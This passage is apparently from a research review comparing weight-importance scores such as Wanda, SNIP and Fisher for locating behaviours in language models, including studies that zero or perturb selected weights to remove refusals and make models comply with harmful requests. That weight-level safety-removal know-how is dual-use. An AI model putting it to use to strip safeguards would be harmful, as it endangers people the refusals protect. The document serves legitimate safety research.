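Correlated inputs affect the surgeon score. Suppose both inputs are ±1 and have the same sign on 19 examples out of 20, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Zeroing W₂₂ on its own produces a mean squared error of 1 in output 2. The surgeon score, which assumes that W₂₁ rises from 0.4 to 1.3 to compensate, is only

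1 − 0.9² = 0.19

The scores of all four weights shrink by the same factor, so W₁₁ still ranks first. Zeroing both weights in row 2 produces an error of 0.16 + 1 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.88. The errors from zeroing each weight separately add up to only 1.16, and the two surgeon scores add up to 0.22.

K-FAC has a different problem, because it multiplies an average over inputs by an average over output slopes. In the original layer, it agrees exactly with the Fisher diagonal. But if x₂ is ±1.5 on half the target examples and zero on the rest, and the loss depends on output 2 only where x₂ is zero, then zeroing W₂₂ no longer changes the loss on any example, and its Fisher score is zero. K-FAC still gives it 0.56, the product of a mean squared input of 1.125 and a mean squared slope of 0.5. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes the general weakness that K-FAC treats inputs and gradients as independent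 and so loses the link between them on individual examples.

### Layer output or final loss

The scores in the table fall into two pairs. Wanda and the layer-wise second-order score measure the change in the layer's output, and both rank W₁₁ first. Unsigned SNIP and the Fisher score use the loss on the behaviour, and both rank W₂₂ first. Within each pair, one score is the square of the other, so going from first to second order does not change the ranking. The ranking depends mostly on whether a score includes the loss on the behaviour. Wei and colleagues make the same distinction, classing Wanda under "output change" and SNIP under "loss change".

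This shows up only with two or more outputs. Sun and colleagues motivate Wanda with an example that has two inputs and one output. With a single output and a constant slope, the loss multiplies every score by the same number, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking.

*GuidedQuant* (Kim, El Halabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the final loss back into a layer-wise score by multiplying the error in each output by the slope of the loss with respect to that output before squaring it. In the example, this changes the layer-wise target scores from 4, 0.56, 0.16 and 2.25 to 0, 0, 0.16 and 2.25, which are the Fisher scores.

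Their experiments use quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. With about two bits per weight, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 23.31 when they minimised the plain output error and 8.83 when they included the slopes, compared with 5.12 for the original model. This is good evidence that some outputs matter far more than others in a real model. But SqueezeLLM, an older method that uses the Fisher diagonal, did worse than both, at 39.58. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the diagonal omitting interactions between weights, although SqueezeLLM also uses a different fitting procedure. Interactions should matter less in localisation, where researchers change far fewer weights.

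Kim and colleagues save memory by averaging the squared slopes over groups of neighbouring outputs. This may be sensible for compression, but it would be a poor choice for localisation. If the two outputs in the example formed one group, both would get a squared slope of 0.5, and W₁₁ would rank first again.

### What a real network adds

In a real network, a layer's outputs pass through many more layers before they affect the response, so a score could also be based on error measured somewhere between the layer and the final loss. *Preserving Deep Representations In One-Shot Pruning* (2024) prunes image classifiers one layer at a time and tries to preserve activations deeper in the network. It reports that error in those activations tracks the network's loss better than the layer's own error does. With a quarter of its weights left, ResNet50 lost 9.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 29.42%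 for the best earlier method of this kind.

Nonlinear layers also make the first-order estimate inexact. Suppose the target loss stopped changing once y₂ had moved by 0.5. Zeroing W₂₂ would change the loss by at most 0.5, but SNIP would still predict 1.5. The prediction of 0.4 for W₂₁ would still be correct, so the two weights would differ much less in importance than in score.

The example also gives each task its own output. If general text used output 2 as well, with a slope of 1, zeroing W₂₂ would change the loss by 1 on general text and by 1.5 on the target. No weight would then serve only the target, so no score could find one.

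Partial sharing can weaken SNIP's advantage. If the target loss had a slope of 0.8 at output 1, W₁₁ would score 1.6 on the target and rank above W₂₂. The set difference could still recover W₂₂, but only with longer lists, such as the top two weights from each dataset.

Most outputs of a language model probably have some effect on the loss for any text, so the gap between the scores should be smaller than in this example. Qi and colleagues added random noise to the top 1% of weights in Llama3-8B-it, without first protecting the weights needed for general ability. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 15.3% to 36.8% when they chose the weights with Wanda, and to 37.6% with SNIP.

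## Direct comparisons of the scores on language models

The near-tie between Wanda and SNIP on Llama3-8B-it comes from a comparison by Qi and colleagues, who ran the same test on eight models with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters. Few other studies apply several scores to the same model and behaviour. These studies edit the selected weights in different ways, and most leave out at least one control that would help interpret the result.

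### Adding noise to the top-ranked weights

Qi and colleagues computed each score on harmful prompts from one collection and added random noise to the top-ranked weights. They then measured how often the model carried out harmful requests from two other collections. The table gives the percentages for one of these, HarmBench, with noise added to the top-ranked 1% of weights.

| Model | No noise | Random weights | Gradient alone | Wanda | SNIP | Expected Safety Impact |
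|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-it | 15.3 | 15.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama3-70B-it | 16.2 | 16.9 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-it | 20.1 | 21.2 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-it | 13.0 | 13.4 | 17.4 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-base | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 78.5 |

Noise on the top SNIP weights did more damage to safety than noise on the top Wanda weights in 78 of 80 comparisons (eight models, five selection sizes and two collections). The margins were small, averaging 2.2 points on HarmBench at the 1% selection size. With 400 requests, sampling error alone could move one of these percentages by about two points. The 0.8-point gap on Llama3-8B-it is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the consistency across models suggests that SNIP has a small real advantage.

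Wanda in turn beat the gradient used alone in 78 of the 80 comparisons. This is surprising because, if the noise has the same spread for every weight, its first-order effect depends on the gradient and not on the size of the weight, so the gradient alone should do best. But noise that is equally likely to raise or lower a weight has no first-order effect on average. The steady loss of safety therefore probably comes from curvature and higher-order terms, which these scores estimate only indirectly, if at all. So the test doesn't check what SNIP predicts about zeroing weights.

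The Expected Safety Impact did far better than the other scores on every model. It differs from SNIP in both of its factors, so the comparison can't show whether the judge's rating or the estimated spread made the difference. On the base model, which has had no explicit safety training, noise on the top SNIP weights raised the percentage by only 0.9 points, compared with 23.4 for the Expected Safety Impact. This hints that the judge's rating matters, because the loss on ready-made refusals may be a poor guide to what such a model does with a harmful request, whereas the judge rates what it does. Using a different judge changed the HarmBench results by less than three points.

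Qi and colleagues tested arithmetic, knowledge and coding in models that they had fine-tuned, but not in the models with added noise. The judge counted a request as successful only if the answer carried it out completely, so a model that produced gibberish would have scored as safe. This gives some indirect protection against mistaking a broken model for an unsafe one. But a model can write a fluent harmful answer and still have lost much of its ability to do arithmetic, so the test shows that the selected weights influence safety without showing that they are specific to it. The test also leaves out magnitude and every curvature-based score.

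### Choosing which weights to edit in unlearning

Magnitude does appear in an older comparison by Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*. Their unlearning experiments use a forget set of material to remove and a retain set that stands for the abilities to keep. Instead of zeroing the selected weights, they let the unlearning procedure update them and freeze all the others. Their score is

Sᵢ = wᵢ · ∂L_forget/∂wᵢ − (1/γ) · (∂L_retain/∂wᵢ) · (∂L_forget/∂wᵢ)

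and they select the weights with the largest absolute values. The first term is the SNIP score on the forget set. The second comes from imagining that the model readjusts after each change to keep its retain loss low. A full calculation would need the Hessian of the retain loss, which Jia and colleagues replace with a single curvature constant γ for every weight.

The derivation assumes that the model already minimises the retain loss, which would make the retain gradient, and therefore the second term, zero. The second term affects the score only to the extent that this assumption fails, so it is better to treat the score as a heuristic and judge it by its results.

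Different choices of γ also produce two quite different scores. For two of their four tasks, Jia and colleagues set γ to 10⁻⁶, which multiplies the second term by a million. For a weight of 0.02 with a forget gradient of 0.001 and a retain gradient of 0.0001, the first term is 0.00002 and the second is 0.1, or 5,000 times as large. The ranking is then close to a ranking by the product of the two gradients, so the top weights are those that strongly affect both datasets. This is nearly the reverse of a set difference, which would select weights that affect only the forget set. Such a weight would have a retain gradient near zero, so it would rank low and could end up frozen. For the other two tasks, γ is 10⁴ or 10⁶, which makes the second term negligible and reduces the score to SNIP.

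The main results are on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, with γ set to 10⁻⁶. Jia and colleagues tested three unlearning procedures on a Llama2-7B-chat model that had learned these facts. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as answers to avoid, and preference optimisation (PO) trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. Each cell shows the average forgetting score, then the average utility score, and higher is better for both.

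| Weights updated | Gradient difference | NPO | PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.245 / 0.904 | 0.245 / 0.904 | 0.245 / 0.904 |
| All | 0.516 / 0.812 | 0.958 / 0.562 | 0.723 / 0.889 |
| Random selection | 0.495 / 0.809 | 0.955 / 0.423 | 0.719 / 0.877 |
| Magnitude | 0.249 / 0.902 | 0.267 / 0.896 | 0.588 / 0.473 |
| Wanda | 0.275 / 0.882 | 0.329 / 0.863 | 0.663 / 0.706 |
| WAGLE | 0.535 / 0.813 | 0.960 / 0.619 | 0.742 / 0.894 |

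Magnitude and Wanda did much worse at forgetting than random selection. Their utility was high under the first two procedures because the models had hardly changed.

Choosing weights for their general importance could well have this effect. If every trainable weight matters to most text, each step towards forgetting also raises the retain loss, and the procedure then counteracts that step. A random selection includes a proportionate share of the weights that matter to the forget set and to little else, while a selection by general importance tends to leave them out. Merullo and colleagues' finding that rare facts depend on directions with little curvature on general text is consistent with this, since facts about invented authors are very rare. The PO results show a different kind of failure. With magnitude, accuracy on the authors that the model should have remembered fell from 86% to 27%,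 as if it had learned to say that it didn't know about any author.

Still, the gap looks too large for this to explain all of it. WAGLE works best when 80–95% of the weights remain trainable. If magnitude selection had kept that many trainable, it would have frozen only the smallest weights, and it is hard to see why that would stop the forgetting almost completely. The paper doesn't clearly state what share of the weights each baseline could update. In a separate test with Wanda, forgetting fell sharply as that share shrank, so some of the gap may come from how many weights were trainable rather than which ones.

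WAGLE's lead is also less secure than it looks from the averages. Under gradient difference, random selection matched or beat WAGLE on three of the four measures in the forgetting average. WAGLE's lead came entirely from the fourth, 1 minus the p-value of a statistical test comparing the model's answers on the two sets. Under NPO, WAGLE and random selection were almost equal at forgetting, but WAGLE kept much more utility.

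A second benchmark, WMDP, measures whether a model has forgotten hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. With gradient difference, WAGLE's average error rate on these questions was 69%, compared with 66% when all the weights could change. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 55% with WAGLE and 45% with all weights. WAGLE did better here than on TOFU, but there was no random selection of weights for comparison, so the gain could come simply from freezing some of the model. With NPO, the average error rate was 60% for magnitude and 51% for Wanda, which reverses their order on TOFU.

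The two tasks with a large γ amount to a direct comparison between SNIP and Wanda, and SNIP did better on both. After unlearning the Harry Potter books, a measure of overlap with the original text was 0.043 with SNIP, 0.063 with Wanda and 0.074 with all weights trainable. On prompts from a safety dataset, the toxicity scores were 0.067, 0.077 and 0.092, respectively. General accuracy always stayed within two percentage points of the fully trainable model. Neither test included selection by magnitude or at random.

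The closest follow-up is the unlearning experiment by Datta and colleagues, who chose whole layers by their weight-times-gradient score. On Gemma3-12B, updating the chosen three quarters of the layers instead of all of them raised utility from 0.532 to 0.589 and one measure of forgetting from 0.289 to 0.360. They made no other comparison, so a random three quarters might have done as well.

### Restoring safety after pruning

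Li and colleagues ran one of the few tests on a safety behaviour that include a Hessian-based score. Pruning made their vision-language models more likely to follow malicious instructions, and they tried to reverse this by restoring a small number of the deleted weights.

They first deleted half the weights in the language part of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads text and images, choosing those with the lowest scores on harmless examples. Next they found the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that most affected the model's response to malicious instructions. Within those heads, they restored deleted weights that scored high on refusals and at least moderately on harmless examples. They did this three times, once each with SNIP, Wanda and SparseGPT's layer-level score.

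| Score | Unsafe responses after pruning | Unsafe responses after restoring | Share of lost safety regained | Utility before and after restoring | Weights restored per million deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 6.36% | 4.17% | 48.9% | 88.74 / 88.76 | 15 |
| Wanda | 14.47% | 11.02% | 27.4% | 88.56 / 88.57 | 2 |
| SparseGPT | 3.10% | 2.68% | 34.4% | 87.26 / 87.25 | 13 |

The intact model gave unsafe responses 1.88% of the time and had a utility of 90.76.

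The ranking of the three scores in this table depends on the measure. SNIP regained the largest share of the lost safety. Wanda produced the largest drop in percentage points, 3.45 compared with 2.19 for SNIP and 0.42 for SparseGPT, and used the fewest weights. The SparseGPT model was the safest at both stages but had the lowest utility.

The rankings conflict because each method uses the same score to choose which weights to delete and which to restore, so each starts its repair from a different damaged model. Wanda's model had the most damage to repair and SparseGPT's had very little, perhaps partly because SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights as it prunes. Restoring weights in SparseGPT's model reduced unsafe responses by one out of 500 on one benchmark and three out of 468 on the other, which is too small a change to support a claim about the value of curvature.

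A fairer design would prune the model once and use each score to choose the same number of weights to restore. It would also include a random choice of weights from the same heads, which Li and colleagues don't test. They do test restoring the whole heads. With Wanda on Qwen2.5-VL, this restored about 650 times as many weights as the short list, but 9.4% of responses on one benchmark were unsafe, compared with 9.0% for the short list. So most of the benefit came from a small fraction of the weights in those heads.

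Only Qwen2.5-VL was tested with all three versions. On the five other models, restoration with Wanda recovered between 15% and 104% of the lost safety, a wider spread than that between the three scores.

A weight qualified only if it was useful for both refusals and harmless examples, so the selection was not a search for behaviour-specific weights. A set difference would instead remove the weights most useful for both.

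### Zeroing whole rows

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compares scores for entire rows of a weight matrix, where zeroing a row sets one output to zero. The scores include magnitude, Wanda and the average size of the output, along with two methods that trace a result back through the network. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the model's output among the units that contributed to it, working back one layer at a time. Neither method is the same as SNIP, but both take into account how the rest of the network uses a row's output.

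In the first test, on general language, Eswar and colleagues scored the rows on Wikipedia text and zeroed the 30% with the lowest scores, which should do little harm if the ranking is good. Llama-3.1-8B then had a perplexity of 98 with integrated gradients, 830 with relevance propagation and about 360,000 with Wanda.

Wanda does very badly on this test, but the test ranks whole rows against each other, while Wanda usually ranks weights within a row. The failure supports including the loss in the score, but it is little evidence of how well Wanda ranks single weights within a row.

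It also shows that a stable ranking is weak evidence of a good one. Wanda's row scores from 8 text samples had a rank correlation of 0.9998 with its scores from 128 samples. The same correlation was 0.913 for relevance propagation, which was much better at finding dispensable rows.

In the second test, Eswar and colleagues tried to make a model refuse more often by zeroing rows that favour complying with harmful requests more than with matched harmless ones. They subtracted a penalty from the scores of rows that also matter to general text. When they zeroed the rows chosen by relevance propagation, the model refused 93% of requests involving crime, compared with 26% when they zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. The choice of rows within each layer therefore mattered, not only the choice of layers.

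The edit harmed the model in two ways that perplexity and easy controls did not reveal. On hate and crime, the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests, and its perplexity rose by only 2 to 4. But its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 22 to 34 percentage points, and its refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a harder set of harmless requests that look dangerous.

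Neither tracing method was consistently better on the refusal test. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, but the two methods split the comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Magnitude and Wanda weren't tested on refusals, so we can't assume they would do as poorly there as they did on general language.

### Magnitude and curvature on narrower tasks

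The quantization experiment by Datta and colleagues also compares magnitude, a surgeon score (SparseGPT's layer-level version) and weight times gradient on programming, with randomly chosen groups of weights as a control. On LLaMA3.2-3B, protecting random groups gave an average of 29.2%, half a point below magnitude and about six points below the other two scores. On Gemma3-12B, random groups gave 52.3%, within a point of all three scores, with standard errors of up to 1.5 points. Datta and colleagues don't report how protecting the chosen weights affected abilities other than programming.

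*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compares ways of choosing which entries of a LoRA correction to train: magnitude, Wanda, and two scores called Ŝ and F̂ that do not rely on weight statistics. Ŝ and F̂ beat a random choice in all four settings, while magnitude did so reliably in three and Wanda in two. Under reinforcement learning, the hardest setting, the results were about 64% for Ŝ, 45% for Wanda, 34% for magnitude and 10% for a random choice. This is indirect evidence about localisation, because a good place to train a new skill may not be where an existing one resides.

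### Where the rankings agree

| Test | Ranking, best first | Random control | General ability measured after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, safety (Qi and colleagues) | Expected Safety Impact, SNIP, Wanda, gradient alone | Yes | No |
| Unlearning, invented authors (Jia and colleagues) | WAGLE, random, Wanda, magnitude | Yes | Yes |
| Unlearning, Harry Potter and toxicity (Jia and colleagues) | SNIP, Wanda | No | Yes |
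| Restoring safety (Li and colleagues) | Depends on the measure | No | Yes |
| Quantization, programming (Datta and colleagues) | Weight times gradient and surgeon score together, then magnitude (on the smaller model only) | Yes | No |

Scores that use the gradient of the loss on the behaviour usually do better than Wanda, which fits the argument that a score should account for how each output affects the response. The margin varies from a point or two in the noise test to a third less overlap with the Harry Potter books. Magnitude is generally weak, and twice it did no better or barely better than chance, but it doesn't always do worse than Wanda.

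There is much less evidence on curvature. Both tests of a surgeon score used the layer-level version, which contains no information about the response. No test in the table used the Fisher diagonal of the model's own loss, although it has the strongest theoretical case of the second-order scores for finding the weights behind a particular behaviour.

None of these papers zeroes the same small number of weights under each score and measures both the behaviour and general ability. Wei and colleagues come closer with Wanda and SNIP, and MathNeuro applies a Wanda-type score to arithmetic. But both also exclude weights that matter for general ability from the selected set, and this step may affect the outcome more than the choice of score.

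## Whether subtracting general-ability weights matters more than the score

Answering any prompt is mostly ordinary language processing, so any reasonable score, whether computed on refusals or on arithmetic, will mostly find weights that every task needs. This is a serious objection to looking for a better score. On this view, comparison with a preservation set isolates the behaviour, and the choice of score matters little. That would also explain why Wanda and SNIP often give similar results.

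### Refusals with and without subtraction

Wei and colleagues provided early evidence for this view using Llama2-7B-chat, a model from 2023. Removing its top refusal weights, whether ranked by Wanda or SNIP, ended the refusals but also cut its average accuracy on six general tasks from 58% to about 35%. Three of the tasks offer two answers and three offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5%, which means the model had lost practically all its measurable ability. It may not even have been giving harmful answers, because Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked certain refusal phrases, and gibberish lacks them too.

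They then used SNIP with a set difference. These are some of the settings they report:

| q (refusals) | p (general text) | Weights removed | Success of plain harmful requests | Success with adversarial suffixes | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.63% | 10% | 97% | 54% |
| 3% | 7% | 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 58% |
| 5% | 6% | 2.10% | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 51% |

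(An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by automated search, that makes a model more likely to comply.)

Removing less than 3% of the weights disabled most refusals, and accuracy stayed above 50%. This is far better than 35%, but the fall from 58% to 51% still removes about a third of the model's accuracy above the guessing level.

The most direct comparison is with both cut-offs at 1%, because the lists without subtraction probably also contained the top 1%. (Wei and colleagues write "top-p%" with p = 0.01, but 0.01% would be less than one weight in most rows.) Subtraction shortened the list by about 37%, and accuracy was 54% instead of about 35%, so removing the shared weights had caused most of the general damage. But only 10% of plain harmful requests now succeeded, so much of the apparent effect on refusals had evidently come from removing the shared weights too.

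Subtraction also helped with a very different score. For each matrix, Wei and colleagues found the main directions in which the layer's outputs vary on refusals. Removing the top direction out of 4,096 cut accuracy to 38%. They then removed only the part of the refusal directions at right angles to the main directions on general text. With six directions removed, 71% of plain harmful requests succeeded and accuracy was 58%. SNIP with a set difference gave 53% accuracy at about the same success rate. The direction-based method uses no gradient and measures only changes in a layer's output, so the result suggests that subtraction matters more than the score. The comparison isn't exact, because removing a direction slightly changes every weight in the matrix.

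Subtraction may also make the choice of target text less important. Wei and colleagues used a set difference and got very similar results from complete refusals and from the opening phrase alone, presumably because subtracting the preservation list had removed the weights for ordinary prose.

### Where the two lists overlap

Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weights on refusals with the top 5% on general text, measuring overlap as the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on either. The lists overlapped less in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices, and comparing directions instead of weights gave the same pattern. Subtracting the general list from the refusal list therefore leaves more candidates in the MLP.

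In 2026, *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* narrowed this down further by applying Wanda with a set difference to the same model and zeroing the selected weights in only some of the matrices:

| Matrices edited | Weights removed | Success of harmful requests | General accuracy (52.2% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.95% | 91% | 47.1% |
| MLP only | 1.87% | 86% | 49.7% |
| Down-projection only | 0.19% | 53% | 51.6% |
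| Attention output only | 0.04% | 20% | 52.0% |

Editing the down-projection alone produced more than half of the full effect on harmful requests with about a fifteenth of the weights. Wanda should work best on this matrix because its input channels are the MLP's own neurons. But the experiment has no control that removes random weights from the same matrix, so the down-projection may be sensitive to the removal of any weights.

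### MathNeuro

The strongest case for subtraction comes from Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, because their method, MathNeuro, does without gradients altogether. It computes a Wanda score for each example and adds up the scores over N examples:

Sᵢⱼ = Σₖ |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾‖

where k runs over the examples. It then takes the set difference between the top K% of each layer on mathematics problems and the top K% on other text.

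Christ and colleagues tested five models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters: Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B and three Llama models. The mathematics set was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The preservation set was either RACE, which tests reading comprehension, or MMLU. They used 500 examples from each dataset and repeated every experiment five times with new samples.

Wanda without subtraction destroyed mathematical ability in every model, but also reading comprehension and general knowledge. In Llama 3.2 1B, mathematics failed at every cut-off from 0.01% to 15%, as one would expect if super weights and other weights on very active channels rank first. With subtraction, mathematical ability still disappeared, but scores on RACE and MMLU fell only about as much as when Christ and colleagues zeroed the same number of random weights.

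In Llama 3.2 1B, K = 15% gave the best results. Subtraction left 1.51% of the model's weights with MMLU as the preservation set and 1.84% with RACE, so more than four fifths of the weights on the mathematics list were also on the general list. Christ and colleagues found the remaining weights spread evenly through the model's blocks and concluded that mathematical reasoning is spread evenly too. But taking the top K% of every layer gives each layer an equal number of candidates, which already makes an even spread likely.

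Multiplying the selected weights by 1.1 (1.01 in the 8-billion-parameter model), instead of removing them, raised GSM8K accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 4–17%. On MATH, a harder collection of problems, the relative gain was 5–35%. Scores on RACE and MMLU hardly changed. The GSM8K gain is weaker evidence than the removal result because it amounts to 6 to 12 more correct answers on a 200-question test, at the best of several multipliers and cut-offs. Strengthening random weights sometimes helped as well.

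### Whether the lost ability is mathematics

RACE and MMLU served as both the preservation sets and the main tests of general ability, which favours the method. Christ and colleagues therefore tried eight more tasks. Removing the weights found with GSM8K also destroyed performance on three other mathematics tests but mostly preserved it on five tests of language and everyday reasoning. One of the five, the dialogue test MuTual, is uninformative because the models scored at chance regardless of which weights were removed.

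The comparison is still flawed because GSM8K requires a long written solution in which one mistake spoils the answer, while most of the general tests only require choosing between given options. An edit that slightly damaged all extended reasoning would look like a loss of mathematical ability. Eswar et al. and Merullo et al. found that edits aimed at other things, such as refusals and memorised text, also hurt mathematics.

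MathQA, one of the three further mathematics tests, partly guards against this explanation because it is multiple-choice. The random control helps less because MathNeuro's weights come from the top of the Wanda ranking and are mostly large, while random weights are mostly small. A better control would use random weights of the same sizes from the same matrices, as Orgad and colleagues did in work on harmful answers. Testing the pruned models on long answers without mathematics, such as summaries or code, would also help.

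### Choosing the preservation set

A set difference can only protect abilities that the preservation set exercises. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights behind harmful answers, their models refused more harmless questions about financial advice, and instruction following declined more than any other general ability. Orgad and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to a mechanism tied to the topics that models learn to refuse. Filtering safety-related prompts out of the preservation set may also have contributed, because it removed the harmless prompts most similar to the target. In a separate experiment on emergent misalignment, one of their edits to Qwen2.5-14B significantly reduced coding ability, which a few hundred general instructions may barely exercise.

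A preservation set can also be too similar to the target. MMLU includes some mathematics questions, and weights that help answer them can end up on the general list. This may be why MathNeuro kept fewer weights with MMLU than with RACE. If both sets consisted of mathematics problems, no weights would be left to remove.

The most useful preservation examples probably resemble the target in everything except the behaviour. For arithmetic, these could be texts full of numbers that require no calculation, such as timetables and sports results. Comparing word problems with reading passages also picks up differences in vocabulary, layout and digits. These differences matter particularly for Wanda, because it measures only how active a channel is.

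MathNeuro still removed mathematical ability when given only one mathematics problem and one general example, but general performance fell more than it did with 500 of each.

### Choosing the two cut-offs

Let t be the score at the cut-off on the target set and u the score at the cut-off on the preservation set. A weight stays on the final list if its target score is at least t and its preservation score is below u, so the ratio of its target score to its preservation score must be greater than t/u. Increasing p lowers u and raises the ratio a weight needs. The two cut-offs therefore determine both how specific a weight has to be and how many weights are left.

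With Wanda, the ratio of target score to general score is the same for every weight in a column. If input j is rⱼ times as active on the target as on general text, the weights that remain in its column have target scores from t up to rⱼu. Suppose t and u are both 1 and an input is 20% more active on mathematics than on general text. Only weights in its column with target scores between 1 and 1.2 remain. A weight with a target score of 3 would remain only if its input were more than three times as active on mathematics. With equal cut-offs, the method therefore tends to keep weights just above the target cut-off and discard those with the highest target scores.

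Changing K can therefore replace the selected weights instead of adding to them. Most weights that barely make the top 1% on mathematics are well within the top 15% on general text, so subtraction would remove them at K = 15%. The "mathematics weights" at these two settings might have very little in common. The same should be true of SparseGPT's layer-level score, since Zhan and colleagues found that its ranking also follows magnitude closely, with correlations of 0.91 in Qwen3-4B and 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B.

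Researchers have settled on very different cut-offs. Wei and colleagues got their best results with p and q between 3% and 9%, especially when the two were similar. Orgad and colleagues used much shorter lists with p far larger than q:

| Model | q (harmful answers) | p (general text) | p divided by q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.004% | 0.07% | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.001% | 0.01% | 10 |
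| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0007% | 0.007% | 10 |

They removed between about 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's weights. Judging by these rounded figures, subtraction cut the target list by roughly 70% or more for Llama, but by less than a third for the larger Qwen model.

In MathNeuro, the best K for removal ranged from 1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 15% for Llama 3.2 1B. In the smaller model, mathematics accuracy fell as K rose to 5%, then levelled off, and began to recover beyond 10%. Christ and colleagues tried eight values of K and reported the best-performing one, so the published results are somewhat optimistic. Orgad and colleagues used a better procedure, choosing p and q on 100 harmful requests they had set aside and then testing the model on a different collection.

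### Ratios and subtracted scores

A set difference uses each score only to decide which side of a cut-off a weight falls on. Softer methods combine the scores themselves. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, rank whole neurons by a ratio:

importance on the data to forget / (importance on the data to keep + ε)

where ε is a small constant and importance depends on how far a neuron's activations depart from zero. Another option is to subtract a multiple of the preservation score from the target score, much as Eswar and colleagues do with whole rows. (WAGLE also has a subtracted term, but it is a product of two gradients.)

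These methods can disagree completely. The table compares three weights, using cut-offs of 0.5 on the target and 0.1 on the preservation set.

| Weight | Target score | Preservation score | Set difference | Ratio with ε = 0 | Target minus preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | Struck out | 2.5 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 | Kept | 20 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Never listed | 100 | 0.0099 |

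Subtracting the scores ranks A first, although removing A would do a lot of general damage. The ratio ranks C first, although C hardly affects anything. Only the set difference picks B, which is important for the target and nearly irrelevant to general text. With ε at 0.01, the ratio also ranks B first, because C's ratio falls to about 1. The constant then works like a cut-off and has to be chosen well.

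With signed first-order scores, the target score minus λ times the preservation score predicts how much removing a weight raises the target loss, minus λ times how much it raises the preservation loss. In theory, ranking by this difference gives the best trade-off for a fixed number of removed weights, as long as the first-order predictions hold and the weights don't interact. But a weight with a negative preservation score ranks higher because removing it is predicted to improve general ability, and signs on the preservation set are unreliable. λ also has to balance two losses that may be on different scales. A set difference avoids this scaling problem because it uses only ranks.

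With Wanda, a ratio is also the same for every weight in a column, so ranking by it amounts to removing whole input channels. This is reasonable for Pochinkov and Schoots, who want to remove whole neurons, but the ratio can't be used to find individual weights.

### What subtraction cannot fix

Subtraction only removes weights from a list, so it can't add any that the target score missed. It also can't distinguish two weights that have the same score on both datasets. With Wanda, any two weights of equal magnitude that share an input have the same score on every dataset. A list that includes a refusal weight will therefore also include any weight of equal magnitude on the same input, even one with no role in refusal, whatever the preservation set.

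Bystanders do little harm if the aim is only to remove a behaviour and keep general ability, because the preservation list excludes the ones that matter most to general text. A method can therefore pass the two-sided test with a list of mostly irrelevant weights, which is a serious problem if the aim is to find out which weights produce the behaviour.

The refusal experiments by Orgad and colleagues are the best evidence that subtraction isn't the only choice that matters. Their method and Wei and colleagues' both use a preservation set and had similar effects on the model's behaviour, but Wei and colleagues' method removed thousands of times as many weights and did somewhat more damage to general ability. The difference must come from the other choices, which include Orgad and colleagues' signed scores and their use of harmful answers instead of refusals. Wei and colleagues also ranked weights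 within rows, and removing even one weight from each row of 4,096 weights would remove 0.024% of a matrix, many times the share that Orgad and colleagues removed.

This suggests that the sign, the target examples and the way of ranking can matter more than the choice between Wanda and unsigned SNIP. It doesn't show that a score must include the loss, because Wei and colleagues' SNIP score includes it too.

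### Crossing the score with subtraction

To separate the effect of the score from that of subtraction, an experiment would use several scores with and without subtraction, zero the same number of weights each time, and measure both the behaviour and general ability. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) come close in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, where they used SNIP and Wanda on four models, with and without subtracting the weights that matter for harmless instructions. But they only compared the lists of weights selected using ten safety datasets and didn't measure what happens when those weights are removed.

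For Llama-2-7B-chat, the overlap between the ten lists is the number of weights on all ten divided by the number on at least one. Across different cut-offs, subtraction reduced this overlap from 0.57–0.72 to 0.27–0.35 for Wanda and from 0.29–0.42 to 0.17–0.24 for SNIP. Many of the weights the lists shared were therefore general-purpose, more so for Wanda than for SNIP. Subtraction also brought the two scores closer together on this measure.

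For behaviour, one has to combine two papers that used the same model and similar data:

| Score | Subtraction | Weights removed | Success of plain harmful requests | General accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda or SNIP (Wei and colleagues) | No | Probably 1% | Refusals lost completely | 58% / about 35% |
| SNIP (Wei and colleagues) | Yes | 2.99% | 87% | 58% / 52% |
| Wanda (*How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*) | Yes | 2.95% | 91% | 52.2% / 47.1% |

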